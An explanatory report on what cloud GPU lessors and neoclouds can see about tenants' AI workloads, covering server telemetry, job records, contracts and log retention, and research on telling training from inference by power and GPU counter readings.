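Invoices may show only that a customer reserved capacity, but out-of-band readings are enough to show whether the customer used it. NVIDIA's partners have to report, for every server, the account and project it belongs to and whether it is switched on and in use. A server can be on but idle, in which case its GPU power would stay low.

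### Network cards and switches

Some lessors place a data processing unit (DPU) between the server and the network and keep control of it. A DPU runs its own operating system and can have its own BMC. NVIDIA's *BMC Sensor Data* lists the BMC readings from the company's BlueField DPUs, including link status, temperatures, voltages and power. The lessor can learn little about the workload from these readings, but can learn more from the DPU's operating system, which can filter and count the tenant's traffic.

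A lessor can also run a BlueField as an ordinary network card. In that mode the BMC no longer has the DPU's system logs, according to NVIDIA's *Unsupported BMC Functionalities in NIC Mode*. The login records in those logs cover only logins to the DPU itself, so they wouldn't have included the tenant's staff.

NVIDIA requires flow logs for all traffic that enters or leaves its virtual network at a partner. For each connection, a flow log typically gives the addresses and port numbers at both ends, the protocol, the time and the amount of data, but not the data's contents. It could show a tenant downloading 40 terabytes from a public dataset host over a weekend, or the address from which somebody logged in. If a reseller's customer connects directly from its own office, the lessor has a clue to the end user's identity that isn't in the order. If the customer goes through a virtual private network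 or the reseller's gateway, the log contains only that intermediate address.

Each port on a network switch counts bytes, packets and errors, and the lessor works out the average traffic rate from the difference between two readings. An increase of 3 terabytes in one minute means an average of 400 gigabits per second. On the internal network, these counters show which servers are sending and receiving heavily at the same times, which suggests how many of them are working on one job.

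The counters miss data that the eight GPUs in an H100 server exchange with each other, because it never reaches an outside switch. In a GB200 rack, NVLink switches connect GPUs across servers, and NVIDIA requires partners to supply telemetry from those switches too.

### Storage outside the server

The BMC may report the temperature of the server's own drives but not what the tenant stores on them. Training clusters usually need shared storage as well, and if the lessor runs it, the tenant's files are on the lessor's system. DigitalOcean's *Bare Metal GPUs How-Tos* includes instructions for connecting a server to shared files through an encrypted tunnel, which protects the files only in transit.

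NVIDIA requires the high-speed file systems that its partners provide to have a changelog that records each creation, renaming and deletion of a file or directory, with the ID numbers of the user and the user's group. Such changelogs normally include file names. A lessor that could read one might see that a training run saves a checkpoint (a copy of the model at that point) every few hours, under a name that includes the model's size or the number of completed steps. The partner's file service also has to work with NVIDIA's user directory, which could link an ID number in the changelog to a person's name.

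NVIDIA asks for the changelog to audit its own storage, and this request doesn't give the partner permission to use the changelog for other purposes. NVIDIA's definition of tenant data includes metadata and anything the tenant's use of the service generates, unless the contract excludes it. A tenant that wants to keep file records from its lessor can run its own storage software on rented servers, an arrangement that NVIDIA's requirements also cover.

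### What the lessor does not ordinarily see

Without shared storage or the tenant's help, the lessor doesn't ordinarily see file names, code, training data or model weights. During a run the weights are in the GPUs' memory. The BMC may be able to measure that memory's power and temperature, but the readings don't include its contents.

The lessor also doesn't know who uses the accounts the tenant creates on the server. It does know who uses its own portal and programming interfaces. NVIDIA requires partners to keep audit logs for at least 30 days and to be able to export them with the tenant, the project, the person or program that acted, the time and, where it applies, the network address. These logs record who creates, restarts and deletes servers. A researcher who logs in to a server directly and starts a training run may never use the portal, and might work for a company the lessor has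 never heard of.

### Repair

A hardware fault produces some of the lessor's most specific records. For each repair, NVIDIA wants partners to provide the ticket's number and dates, the machine's permanent identifier, the type of part, a description of the fault, the action taken, the customer's account and the date the machine went into production. A single old ticket could therefore connect an account to a physical machine. It wouldn't identify the job that was running when the part failed, unless the tenant mentioned it in the description.

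The BMC can report a failed part, but finding the cause may take more information. Lenovo's *Compute tray problems* explains how to collect fault logs from GB300 racks using the BMC's address and credentials, along with tools that the technician installs on the host. On a rented server, the tenant might have to run such tools itself or return the machine so that the lessor can run them. Tenants may also need the lessor's help to change basic settings. DigitalOcean's tenants must file a support ticket to change the BIOS, the software that starts the server, and some changes mean setting up the server again.

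For planned maintenance, NVIDIA expects to be able to delay returning a server for at least two weeks, which gives a long-running job time to reach a convenient stopping point. The tenant's data may still be on the drives when the technician receives the server, protected only by whatever encryption the drives have. For storage servers that it manages itself, NVIDIA wants the option to skip wiping during repairs such as replacing a power supply, because the same tenant will get the server back.

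### Return and disk wiping

When a tenant gives up a server for good, NVIDIA requires the partner to destroy the encryption keys for all data drives, which leaves the data unreadable. Before the next tenant arrives, the partner must also clear the GPUs' memory, reset the BIOS and the security chip, and return all firmware to a known good state. These steps remove the tenant's code, weights and any logs it kept on the server, which would have been the best evidence of what it ran.

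The wipe doesn't affect the lessor's records outside the server. Two months later, an investigator might still find the order, the invoices, the repair tickets and some archived telemetry. Under NVIDIA's minimum retention periods, the partner could already have deleted the console output and the audit logs. Partners must preserve evidence from security incidents for at least 12 months, but an ordinary, unreported training run wouldn't count as an incident.

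### When NVIDIA is the tenant

NVIDIA requires partners to deliver at least 99.95% of telemetry records, which include metrics and logs, within 120 seconds of observation. The network metrics cover external connections, traffic between GPUs, the management network, the NVLink switches in GB200 and later systems, and each server's network connection. The logs include flow logs, switch logs and the BMCs' event logs. NVIDIA gives each partner a detailed list, and the partner must confirm in writing what it can deliver and when.

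The records go to DGX Cloud, so NVIDIA receives them as the partner's tenant. A tenant can always measure its own servers from the inside, but NVIDIA also gets readings from the partner's switches and management hardware, which many lessors would keep private. This makes the chipmaker another observer, with its own nearly live copy of the partner's records. An investigator could ask NVIDIA for them if the partner had deleted its copy or refused to share it.

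If NVIDIA's own staff are using the servers, NVIDIA is also the end user. If NVIDIA lets another company use them, the partner's records still list NVIDIA as the tenant, and NVIDIA, not the partner, can match those records to its customer. The partner must also give NVIDIA's cluster fixed outgoing internet addresses that no other tenant shares. A website that logged one of these addresses could trace a visit to the cluster with the partner's help, but would need NVIDIA's help to find out who was using it.

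### NVIDIA's fleet-monitoring software

Companies that don't supply DGX Cloud can also send telemetry to NVIDIA, through an optional service called Fleet Intelligence. When NVIDIA announced the software in December 2025, it said that customers would choose whether to install it and that NVIDIA GPUs contain no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. NVIDIA has since made the service generally available for free to owners, operators and cloud tenants of its data center GPUs.

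The service relies on an agent, a small program on each server that sends readings to a cloud service that NVIDIA manages. According to NVIDIA (2026), the agent reports GPU power, temperature, clock speeds, utilization, memory and errors, as well as processor, disk and network use, driver versions and containers (packages in which programs run). NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* distinguishes these recurring measurements from a description of the machine, which the agent sends once, then again when something changes. NVIDIA says the agent collects only machine telemetry and state data and can't change the server's settings.

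Whoever enrolls the servers sees the results on a dashboard. On bare metal that would normally be the tenant, since installing the agent requires administrator rights. The lessor wouldn't see the dashboard unless the tenant shared it. NVIDIA hosts the service and gathers anonymous fault data from all the machines that use it, to help predict failures.

Fleet Intelligence could preserve evidence for longer than the lessor does. It keeps data for 365 days by default, according to NVIDIA's *Settings*, although the customer can change the period. NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence Release Notes* describe an option to remove machines automatically once they have been offline for a set time, but these machines still appear in inventory and error reports. The agent can also list a server's system UUID, an identifying number. If the lessor has the same number in its inventory, anyone with both records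 could match a tenant's GPU readings to the physical machine.

The software is weaker evidence of where the GPUs are. NVIDIA's *Inventory* says that the agent passes along a "compute zone", a label provided by the person enrolling the server, and that a server without one appears as "Unassigned", although TechSpot reported that the software shows the GPUs' physical location. An operator with smuggled chips could enter the name of a different site, not install the agent, or stop an installed agent from reporting with a single command, which NVIDIA's *Usage* documents for taking machines out of service. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, the service can check cryptographically that a GPU is genuine and has not been tampered with, but a smuggled GPU could pass that check too.

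## What can a neocloud see when it runs the cluster software?

A neocloud that runs the cluster software can usually see which job a group of GPUs is running, the user name it was submitted under and when it started. A bare-metal lessor's out-of-band readings would show only that those GPUs were busy. The neocloud gets most of this information without opening the tenant's files. To read the code, training data or weights, its staff would need privileged access (a login with administrator rights on the tenant's machines or storage).

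### One job from login to checkpoint

Suppose a researcher at a tenant company trains a model for ten days on 512 H100 GPUs, which fill 64 servers. The company uses SUNK, CoreWeave's product for running Slurm on Kubernetes.

The researcher first connects to a login server, a small machine for submitting jobs. According to CoreWeave's *SUNK v8.0.0 release* (2026), SUNK copies user names and groups from a directory every 60 seconds by default. It can also create a separate login server for each user, with a name that includes the user name. The login server would normally log the time of each connection and the network address it came from, which could be the researcher's or an intermediary's. CoreWeave's *Privacy Policy* (2026) also covers logs of the addresses and access times of people who use its websites and services.

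The researcher then submits the job with a command that typically gives the job's name, the number of servers and the script to run. Slurm can record each job in an accounting database, and SUNK turns this on by default, according to CoreWeave's *How do I set up Slurm accounting for priority scheduling*. *sacct*, a manual from Slurm's developer, SchedMD, lists more than 100 fields that an administrator can look up in that database. They include the account, user, job name, working directory, list of servers, start and end times, and submission command. The command often names the container image. An image name like "protein-model-v3" would hint at the job's purpose, while a standard image for a common AI framework would reveal only the framework.

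CoreWeave's *Slurm Cluster* describes a table with a row for each running job, showing its name, user, account, number of servers, running time, GPU use, and the amount of data it has read from and written to shared storage in the past hour. A training job typically produces a large spike in reads at the start, when it loads the model and data, then smaller spikes in writes at regular intervals, when it saves checkpoints.

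The neocloud can estimate the model's size from the size of those writes. Many training programs save about 14 bytes per weight: two for the weight itself and 12 for other values needed to resume training. If the researcher's job writes about a terabyte every three hours, the model might have about 70 billion weights. The estimate would be wrong if the job saved only the weights or kept several copies.

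Hardware faults also leave a record. CoreWeave's *Slurm Job Metrics* describes an H100 job whose estimated computing rate fell from 500 quadrillion operations a second to zero because a GPU memory error made Slurm remove a server. Slurm's database can store the name of the server whose failure ended a job. With an inventory that matches server names to machines, the neocloud could connect that job to the server's repair ticket. The ticket alone would rarely identify the job.

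| Record | Where it would be | On by default in SUNK? |
|---|---|---|
| Account, user, job name | Slurm's accounting database | Yes |
| GPU count, start and stop times | Slurm's accounting database | Yes |
| Source address | Login server's log | Normally |
| Container image | Submission command | If the command names it |
| Job script and environment settings | Slurm's accounting database | No, in standard Slurm |
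| Storage volume | Kubernetes records | Yes |
| Each object read or written in object storage | Audit log in the customer's own storage | No |
| Traffic between GPUs | Job dashboard | Only with an extra monitoring feature |
| Errors | Slurm's accounting database and server alerts | Yes |

The object storage log would be especially useful to an investigator, because it lists authenticated reads, writes and deletions, and records when someone creates or revokes an access key. But according to CoreWeave's *Audit logging*, customers have to request this logging. CoreWeave writes the log to storage that the customer manages and pays for, so the customer may be able to delete it.

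### Readings for the job and for each GPU

Most GPU readings come from a particular server or GPU, and the software has to match them to a job. CoreWeave says it labels its job metrics with the account, job ID, job name and server. Anyone with these labels can find the readings from the same servers over the same period and assign them to the job. The user label is a number, so the user's name has to be looked up separately.

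NVIDIA's Run:ai, another program for scheduling AI work, can report some of the same measurements at several levels. NVIDIA's *Metrics and Telemetry* lists processor use, memory use and allocated GPUs for whole workloads, and utilization and memory use for individual GPUs. An administrator has to turn on the more detailed GPU readings, such as traffic over NVLink. For inference with NVIDIA's packaged models, Run:ai can also count requests and measure how long users wait for the first part of an answer. These figures show how busy a service is, but not what users asked it.

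The neocloud can estimate a job's total computation from its size and length. The ten-day job on 512 GPUs uses 122,880 GPU-hours. CoreWeave's dashboard estimates the computing rate from the share of time in which the GPUs' tensor cores, the circuits that do most of the arithmetic in AI training, are active. The estimate uses a top speed of 1,979 trillion operations a second for an H100. At 40% activity, the job would total about 3.5 × 10²³ operations. That top speed is for 8-bit arithmetic, and an H100 is about half as fast with 16-bit numbers, so the total for a 16-bit run would be about half as large. CoreWeave warns that tensor core activity is only an upper limit on how efficiently the model uses the hardware.

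CoreWeave's optional tool for finding slow GPUs measures how quickly the GPUs in a job exchange data and sorts the results by the size of the communicating group. The group sizes suggest how the tenant has divided the model among its GPUs.

Other neoclouds keep similar data, though perhaps not for long. Crusoe, an American neocloud, collects metrics from its managed Slurm clusters every 60 seconds and keeps them for 30 days, according to its *Slurm Metrics*. By default, these include the number of jobs in each state for every user and account. SchedMD's *Metrics Guide* advises against storing these counts because each user adds to the volume of data. The counts could show that a user had three jobs running on a given evening, but not what those jobs were called.

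### How long the job history lasts

Job records in the accounting database can outlast the metrics by years, depending on how the operator sets it up. Slurm can delete old records automatically, and SchedMD notes that Slurm archives them first only if the operator turns that option on.

*Purging of job_script and job_env from the database in 26.05* (Nielsen, 2026) reports that stored job scripts accumulated without limit until Slurm 26.05 added a way to delete them. The July 2026 version of SUNK installs Slurm 25.11, so a customer that stores scripts in the database could build up a long history of them. These scripts are often more revealing than anything else in the database, since they can contain the model's settings and the locations of its training data.

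A job history can also be lost by accident. CoreWeave warns that customers who move to the July version with the standard upgrade command will delete their accounting database.

### When staff need privileged access

An administrator can look up every user's jobs in Slurm, but Slurm's database doesn't contain the training data or the weights. To see those, someone has to open the tenant's storage or read the memory of a running program.

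CoreWeave's engineers request temporary access to customers' systems through a tool called Teleport. Customers can approve each request themselves only if they turn on an option described in CoreWeave's *Support Access Management*. With the option on, the customer sees the reason for each request and the permissions it would grant, and has two hours to respond. Approved access ends after eight hours by default. Engineers who need to work on a physical server typically log in with an account that can use sudo, a command that runs other commands as administrator. This would normally let them read files on the server and inspect its running programs, unless the tenant encrypts data in use.

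The session log lists the commands the engineer ran, and customers who use the option can request it for 12 months. CoreWeave does not commit to keeping the separate log of requests and approvals for customers to request later. An investigator who arrives after ten months might therefore learn what an engineer did on a server but not who allowed it. To prevent this, customers can have CoreWeave forward the approval log to their own systems as it is produced.

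The Kubernetes audit log records changes to the cluster and who made them, but it can omit the most sensitive activity. According to Alibaba Cloud, the log on its Kubernetes service records by default that someone opened a session inside a running container, but not the commands they typed.

### Support tickets and debugging

A tenant with a broken training job may volunteer information that the neocloud's monitoring tools would never collect. For example, a researcher whose job keeps crashing might paste the last 200 lines of its output into a Slack channel shared with CoreWeave. Those lines could include the dataset's name, the model's dimensions, the latest training results and a file path containing a colleague's name.

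CoreWeave's privacy policy covers support messages, attachments and customer-facing Slack conversations, and lets the company use them for debugging and product development. The policy distinguishes these from data that CoreWeave processes on a customer's behalf. The same output could therefore fall under stricter rules in a researcher's storage than after the researcher posts it in a support conversation.

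Staff also learn about workloads by talking to customers. CoreWeave says customers in its trial program, ARENA, must take part in regular check-ins about their usage and performance. An engineer on these calls might know what a customer is training even if its jobs have meaningless names.

Support records are patchy, though, because a run without problems may produce no tickets. The neocloud also has little reason to check what a customer tells it about a project, as long as the information helps fix the fault.

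### What the contracts allow

CoreWeave's *Terms of Service* (2022) let the company "access, read, preserve, and disclose any information" that it reasonably believes is necessary for purposes such as answering government requests, enforcing its terms, investigating fraud and responding to support requests. A large customer can negotiate narrower terms. Under CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta, CoreWeave may access Meta's content only as necessary to provide the service or as the law requires. A separate clause covers disclosure to government bodies for reasons that include court orders and security risks, but not the enforcement of CoreWeave's own terms. CoreWeave must notify Meta before such a disclosure where the law allows.

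The European neocloud Nebius limits its use of customer data to performing its agreement with the customer, but regularly monitors its services for unauthorized or malicious use. The agreement doesn't specify what this monitoring examines.

| Subject | CoreWeave's public terms | CoreWeave's contract with Meta | Nebius's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to content | Allowed for a broad list of reasons | To provide the service or as the law requires | To perform the agreement |
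| Usage data | Privacy policy allows use for operating and improving services | CoreWeave owns statistics, which must not identify Meta | Nebius may analyze usage patterns to improve services |
| Monitoring for abuse | CoreWeave may investigate possible violations | CoreWeave may monitor use of the service | Nebius regularly monitors for malicious use |
| Retention | On request, deletion within 180 days, after a recovery period of up to 30 days | Deletion on request; public copy omits the deadline | No duty to keep customer data after a trial |
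| Disclosure | Allowed for the same broad list of reasons | Notice to Meta first, where the law allows | Software sellers on its marketplace may get the customer's name and usage statistics |

The companies behind the largest training runs have the most power to negotiate, so the public terms are probably a poor guide to what a neocloud may read during such a run. The statistics clause in Meta's contract is also of limited use to an investigator, because CoreWeave can keep the statistics for its own business only in a form that doesn't identify the customer.

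Contracts also differ on whether a job's name is confidential. In its agreement, Nebius excludes resource names and tags from customer data and tells customers not to put confidential information in them. CoreWeave's public terms define customer data as everything the customer uploads or creates on CoreWeave's infrastructure, which could arguably include the name a researcher gives a job.

NVIDIA collects configuration data and measurements such as the number of executions and GPU run time for Cloud Functions, a service that runs customers' programs on demand. It uses this data partly for invoicing. SF Compute, which runs a marketplace for GPU time, says each listing gives the price, start time, number of servers, duration, region and type of machine. A buyer can complete a trade without explaining what the machines are for.

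### Isolation between tenants

Neoclouds commission outside audits of their security but usually share the full reports only with customers who agree to keep them confidential. Much of the public evidence therefore comes from engineers describing systems they built themselves.

Two Adobe engineers give one such account on the website of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which oversees Kubernetes. Adobe's infrastructure team collected GPU readings from thousands of namespaces, the divisions Kubernetes uses to separate teams, into one central store. According to the engineers, anyone allowed to query that store could have read every other team's data, so Adobe kept all the teams out. As a result, one team didn't notice that its GPU had been idle for eleven days. The engineers solved this with a program that restricts every query to the requesting team's namespace.

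The fix stops the teams from seeing each other's metrics, but the infrastructure team still has the complete store. A neocloud that gathers its customers' metrics centrally would have similar access. But Adobe was separating its own departments, and a neocloud may separate outside customers more strictly, for example by giving each one its own cluster.

Slurm's built-in metrics have a similar weakness. When an administrator turns them on, anyone who can reach Slurm's controller over the network can read them without a password, unless the administrator has restricted access. The metrics can include user names and the number of jobs each user has waiting. SchedMD also recommends firewalls and network separation. If an operator takes none of these measures, one tenant could learn who works for another.

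### Why the neocloud may still know little

A tenant can rent a managed Kubernetes cluster and install its own copy of Slurm inside it. Kubernetes would show containers that start once and run for months, while hundreds of training jobs start and finish inside them. Even in SUNK, where CoreWeave supplies both programs, Kubernetes reports almost no processor or memory use for the containers that run Slurm jobs, because Slurm manages the jobs' processes separately. CoreWeave tells customers to use the metrics from its Slurm software instead. If the tenant runs Slurm itself, the neocloud may not have those metrics. It would still know which servers were busy, but not how many jobs were running on them or whose they were.

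Tenants can also limit the records kept in a cluster that the neocloud manages. SUNK lets a customer keep the accounting database on an outside system, and Crusoe's customers can turn off the collection of Slurm metrics with one setting. Neither choice is suspicious in itself, since a company may want all its job records in one place.

The remaining records may reveal little. A job called "run-0417" with a standard container image could be anything from a test to the tenant's main model. Nebius's rule against putting confidential information in resource names gives careful tenants another reason to choose names like this.

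User names don't reliably identify individuals when several people share an account. For example, fifty researchers might submit jobs through an internal website that passes them all to Slurm under one user name. The database would list that name for every job, with the website's server as the source address. Only the tenant's records could show which researcher started a particular run.

The contracts do little to fill this gap. Under CoreWeave's agreement with Meta, an end user is any individual who uses the service on Meta's behalf or through Meta's account or passwords. Meta is responsible for what these people do and promises not to give CoreWeave inaccurate information about them, but these terms don't require it to name them all. Nebius makes its customers responsible for authenticating their own users.

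Even a personal account may not show who employs the researcher. If a tenant adds an outside consultancy's engineers to its staff directory, SUNK copies their user names along with everyone else's, and the neocloud may be unable to tell the consultancy's engineers from the tenant's employees.

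## Can the operator tell training from other work?

Even when a job's name doesn't show what it is, its GPUs draw power, fill their memory and exchange data. Two experiments used such signals to separate training from other work. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports about 98% accuracy, and *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reports about 97%. Neither experiment used more than eight GPUs at once. For clusters of thousands, the evidence comes from a simulation and from the power records of companies that already knew what they were running.

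### Why training leaves a pattern

A training run repeats a cycle, called an iteration, many thousands of times. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of data and makes predictions. In the backward pass, the program calculates how much each weight contributed to the errors. The optimizer update then changes the weights. When many GPUs train one model, they must combine their results before the weights change, a step called synchronization. Inference needs only the forward pass.

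The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a piece of text takes about three times as much as running the finished model on it. An operator can't use this ratio directly, because it doesn't know how much text the tenant is processing. It can learn more from the order and timing of the steps.

Gargiulo and Kulp found that the optimizer update most clearly distinguished training from other work. They expect memory speed to limit this step, which would leave the GPU's arithmetic circuits with less to do and briefly lower its power draw.

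Synchronization can cause a much larger dip, which produces the regular swings in a building's power. In *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, Choukse, Warrier and colleagues describe such swings in every iteration of jobs on tens of thousands of GPUs. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) puts the computing phase at 55 to 80% of each cycle.

Estimates of the dip's size vary widely. *EasyRider* reports that an H100's power can fall by 80% almost instantly, and that a job on 50,000 GPUs might swing between 35 MW and 7 MW. Kimpson and colleagues simulate a drop of about 30%, based on other published measurements. Part of the difference may come from software, because a training program that keeps GPUs computing while they exchange results can have a shallower dip.

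The pattern becomes clearer as the cluster grows. If N GPUs raise their power together, the total rises N times as much as for one GPU, but if they fluctuate independently, the changes partly cancel and the total fluctuation grows only as the square root of N. For 10,000 GPUs, those factors are 10,000 and 100. A single GPU has no others to wait for, so its power varies only slightly with each iteration. When Kimpson and colleagues trained a model on one A100 drawing about 370 watts, each iteration changed the power by only a few watts.

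Inference also has phases. The GPU first processes the user's prompt in a short burst of intense computation, then generates the answer piece by piece. Inference software adds and removes users' requests at every step, so a busy service doesn't settle into one rhythm. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) reports that inference does not create electrical patterns like those of training. That is probably true of a chatbot with many users, but Kimpson and colleagues point out that servers dedicated to processing prompts, or a bulk job such as running a model through a large test set, may repeat a regular cycle.

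### The 2024 proposal

Heim and colleagues propose classifying workloads from metadata, starting with the customer's order and the length of the rental, both of which are in the provider's billing records. In 2024, a customer who asked for tens of thousands of AI chips on a fast shared network was much more likely than other customers to be planning a large training run. The length of the rental shows whether the customer had time to complete a run of a given size.

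Billing records don't show what the customer did with the chips, so the proposal adds technical readings. A large training run should keep the chips busy at a fairly constant rate, while inference usually varies with demand. Training should also move data between chips in patterns that reflect how the program divides the work, and exchange little data with the internet. In six interviews between October 2023 and February 2024, compute providers said they often already collected readings like these to improve their services.

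There was little direct evidence for the idea at the time. Heim and colleagues cited classifiers (programs that sort examples into categories) trained on records of more than 3,000 GPU workloads from an MIT computing center. The classifiers could tell which of ten model designs a workload used with 95% accuracy. The paper included a caution about applying these results to commercial clusters, because the researchers had mostly run the workloads themselves, on only a few hardware setups. Even a 5% error rate might be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. The paper therefore suggested that customers declare what they are running and that the classifier be used to check the declaration, with a follow-up investigation when the result is unclear.

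Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, were less optimistic. They expected that classifying chip activity from power consumption and similar readings would be difficult, but that temporary access to the code could make it feasible by providing correctly labeled examples from the same chips. However, they were considering a harder case, in which a well-resourced government tries to violate an agreement without being caught. Most cloud customers have no reason to put that much effort into hiding their workloads.

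### Nine counters, read once a second

Rahman and Tajdari tested the idea directly using NVML counters, which are read in-band through the GPU driver. Once a second, they recorded how busy the GPU and its memory were, how much memory was in use, the power, the temperature, two clock speeds, and the data sent and received over the GPU's connection to the rest of the server.

The study included 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training and 352 were inference. The other 185 included scientific simulations, cryptocurrency mining, video processing and idle GPUs. The training runs ranged from small image classifiers to language models with 70 billion weights.

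The researchers divided the readings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 statistics for each, such as average power, how fast memory use was rising, and how regularly the power went up and down. They gave these to a random forest, a classifier that here combined the results of 400 decision trees. They never used windows from the same run to both train and test the classifier.

The classifier labeled 98.2% of the windows correctly. It recognized 98.9% of the training windows (recall) and correctly labeled 96.94% of the others as not training (specificity). Accuracy was almost the same with five-second windows.

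A single measure of how hard the GPU is working would not have been enough to identify training. In a separate check on an H100, Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 non-training configurations, mostly inference. In 101 of them, the amount of arithmetic per byte of memory traffic fell within the range for training. The classifier often avoids mistaking such workloads for training by using changes over time.

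The classifier also worked on hardware that wasn't in its training data. The researchers left out each of the nine GPU models in turn and tested the classifier on the missing one. Accuracy was above 99% each time. But when they trained it on a single consumer GPU, it often got fewer than half of the data center examples right. An operator would therefore want training examples from a variety of hardware before relying on the labels.

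The classifier was only 43 to 87% accurate on the hardest disguised workloads when it had no examples of that kind of disguise to learn from. Disguising training generally makes it harder to detect, but also tends to make it slower or more expensive.

The experiment left out some common kinds of work, including data-processing pipelines and inference for many users at once. Such inference may be most of what an operator's customers run. If it looks more like training than the inference in the experiment did, the operator's false-alarm rate will be higher than the published figures.

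### A probe on the power cable

Whoever controls a server's software could falsify its counters. Gargiulo and Kulp instead clamped an external current probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 and took 10 million readings a second for five seconds at a time.

The 930 recordings of ordinary workloads covered 17 openly available language models, with 4 to 21 billion parameters, and 25 non-AI workloads. Each language model ran inference and three kinds of training, with ten fresh starts for each. A random forest sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work, with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

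Most of the signal from the AI workloads was at frequencies below about 20 kHz. The researchers could keep only one in every 256 readings with little effect on the results. That still leaves about 39,000 readings a second, so the finding doesn't suggest that ordinary server or building meters could replace the probe.

The setup made training easier to recognize than it might be in practice. Gargiulo and Kulp made sure that every five-second recording of training contained at least one complete optimizer update. In large runs, an iteration can take longer than five seconds, so a recording of that length could miss the update. Longer recordings would solve this problem. The lack of variety in hardware is a harder problem, because all the data came from a single GPU and Gargiulo and Kulp acknowledge that they haven't established whether the method works on other devices.

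### A simulated building meter

Kimpson and colleagues tried to detect training from the power supply of a whole facility. In their simulations, five minutes of power readings were enough to catch at least 96% of the training runs that the operator made no attempt to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

The method splits the power readings into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures how strongly the power in each piece repeats at frequencies from 0.3 to 1.7 cycles a second. It then searches for a path through the pieces that stays on a strong frequency. A path's score is its average strength minus a penalty for each change of frequency between pieces. If the best score is above a set threshold, the method reports training.

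The test has to allow for changes in frequency because iterations don't all take the same time. An overheating GPU or a congested network link can slow down a whole run for seconds or hours. A simpler test for one fixed frequency detected 98% of the simulated runs whose frequency stayed constant, but only 59% of those whose frequency varied slightly.

Other equipment and programs can also produce regular cycles in power draw. Kimpson and colleagues measured an A100 whose own power management produced a cycle about every two to three seconds when the load varied. A scientific program that repeats the same calculation could also set off an alarm. The simulated inference is also uncertain, because the researchers designed it themselves and had no measured power records to check it against. The 1% false-alarm rate is therefore harder to trust than the detection rate.

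### How many alarms would be right?

Even a very accurate classifier can produce many false alarms if training is rare. Training made up 62% of the runs in Rahman and Tajdari's experiment, but its share of the work run by an operator's customers could be very different.

Suppose an operator classifies 1,000 samples, of which 50 are training. With a recall of 98.9%, the classifier flags about 49 of the 50. With a specificity of 96.94%, it also wrongly flags 3.06% of the other 950, or about 29. About 63% of the 78 flagged samples are therefore training.

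The share of alarms that are correct is rp / (rp + (1 − s)(1 − p)), where p is the share of samples that are training, r is the recall and s is the specificity. The table applies this formula to three mixes of work.

| Training samples in 1,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 495 | 15 | 97% |
| 50 | 49 | 29 | 63% |
| 10 | 10 | 30 | 25% |

Overall accuracy does not show the problem. In the middle row, the classifier labels 97% of samples correctly, but a program that labeled every sample "not training" would be right 95% of the time and find no training.

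The operator can make the classifier's alarms more reliable by checking only customers with enough hardware for a large training run, as Heim and colleagues recommend. If about half of the samples from those customers were training, the first row of the table would apply, provided the classifier worked as well on large clusters as it did in the experiment. The operator could also require stronger evidence before the classifier raises an alarm. Rahman and Tajdari suggest that a cloud provider might prefer this to avoid bothering legitimate customers, while a regulator looking for secret training might accept more false alarms.

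A day contains 2,880 windows of 30 seconds, so at the rate above, a GPU that never trains anything would set off about 88 false alarms daily. An operator would need to combine the results before acting on them. Kimpson and colleagues did this with their five-minute results and got only three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days that had no large training run. Real mistakes may cluster more than simulated ones, though, because a single inference job that resembles training may do so in every window for a week and set off thousands of false alarms.

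### Who could take the measurements?

| Measurement | Who could take it | Largest test |
|---|---|---|
| Nine NVML counters, once a second | Neocloud in a managed cluster; tenant on bare metal | Eight GPUs in one server |
| Current in a GPU's power cables | Owner of the server, with someone on site | One GPU |
| Building power, at least twice a second | Colocation operator, or a tenant that runs the building | Simulation |

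A neocloud that runs the cluster software is best placed to use the counters, but it often needs them less because the job's name or script may already show that it is training. A bare-metal lessor would benefit more from them, but without the tenant's help it has only out-of-band readings, such as GPU power. Rahman and Tajdari didn't report results for those readings alone. Heim and colleagues cite older classifiers for scientific computing that used only power. The lessor's readings might therefore be enough, but someone would have to test them on AI clusters.

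Stored readings may also be too sparse to classify. At Omnia's default of one reading every 10 seconds, a 30-second window would contain three readings of each kind instead of the 30 the classifier used. An operator that wants to know later what a tenant was running might do better to classify the work as it happens and save the labels, which take far less space than the readings.

Fitting the current probe requires opening the server. A lessor or neocloud could do this before a tenant arrives, but a colocation operator would need the tenant's permission to open the tenant's machine. With one probe per GPU, as in the experiment, covering a whole 512-GPU job would take 512 probes. Measuring a few GPUs might be enough, since all the GPUs in a synchronized run follow the same cycle.

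At the building level, existing meters are often unsuitable. In the Meta data center that Ardestani and colleagues describe, the rack power supplies average their readings over one second, and the monitoring system logs the result every few seconds. In the simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, averaging over one second reduced the detection rate to 32%, even with frequent readings.

### What happens with thousands of GPUs?

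Ardestani and colleagues confirm that the physical pattern exists at full scale in Meta's data center. They report that when most of the GPUs in a cluster work on one large training job, their power swings add up across the whole 83,000-GPU site. But Meta already knew which job was running, and it didn't test whether an outsider with the same records could tell training from other work, or how often that outsider would be wrong.

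Such a test would need records from several large clusters, with known examples of training, inference for many users, and both at once. Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure real training on multiple GPUs with an external meter, but they don't yet have the equipment. Training on more GPUs could be easier to identify, because the synchronized pattern is stronger and there is more network traffic for a classifier to use. But a large site may run many jobs at the same time, and power smoothing like Meta's can remove the pattern.

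The difference between training and inference may become less clear. In reinforcement learning, a common way to improve a model after its initial training, the model generates many answers, and the program uses scores for those answers to update the weights. Generating the answers is inference, and it can make up most of the job's computation. A classifier that examines 30 seconds at a time might switch between labels during a single job, and each label could be correct for its window. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation.

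### What the label "training" leaves out

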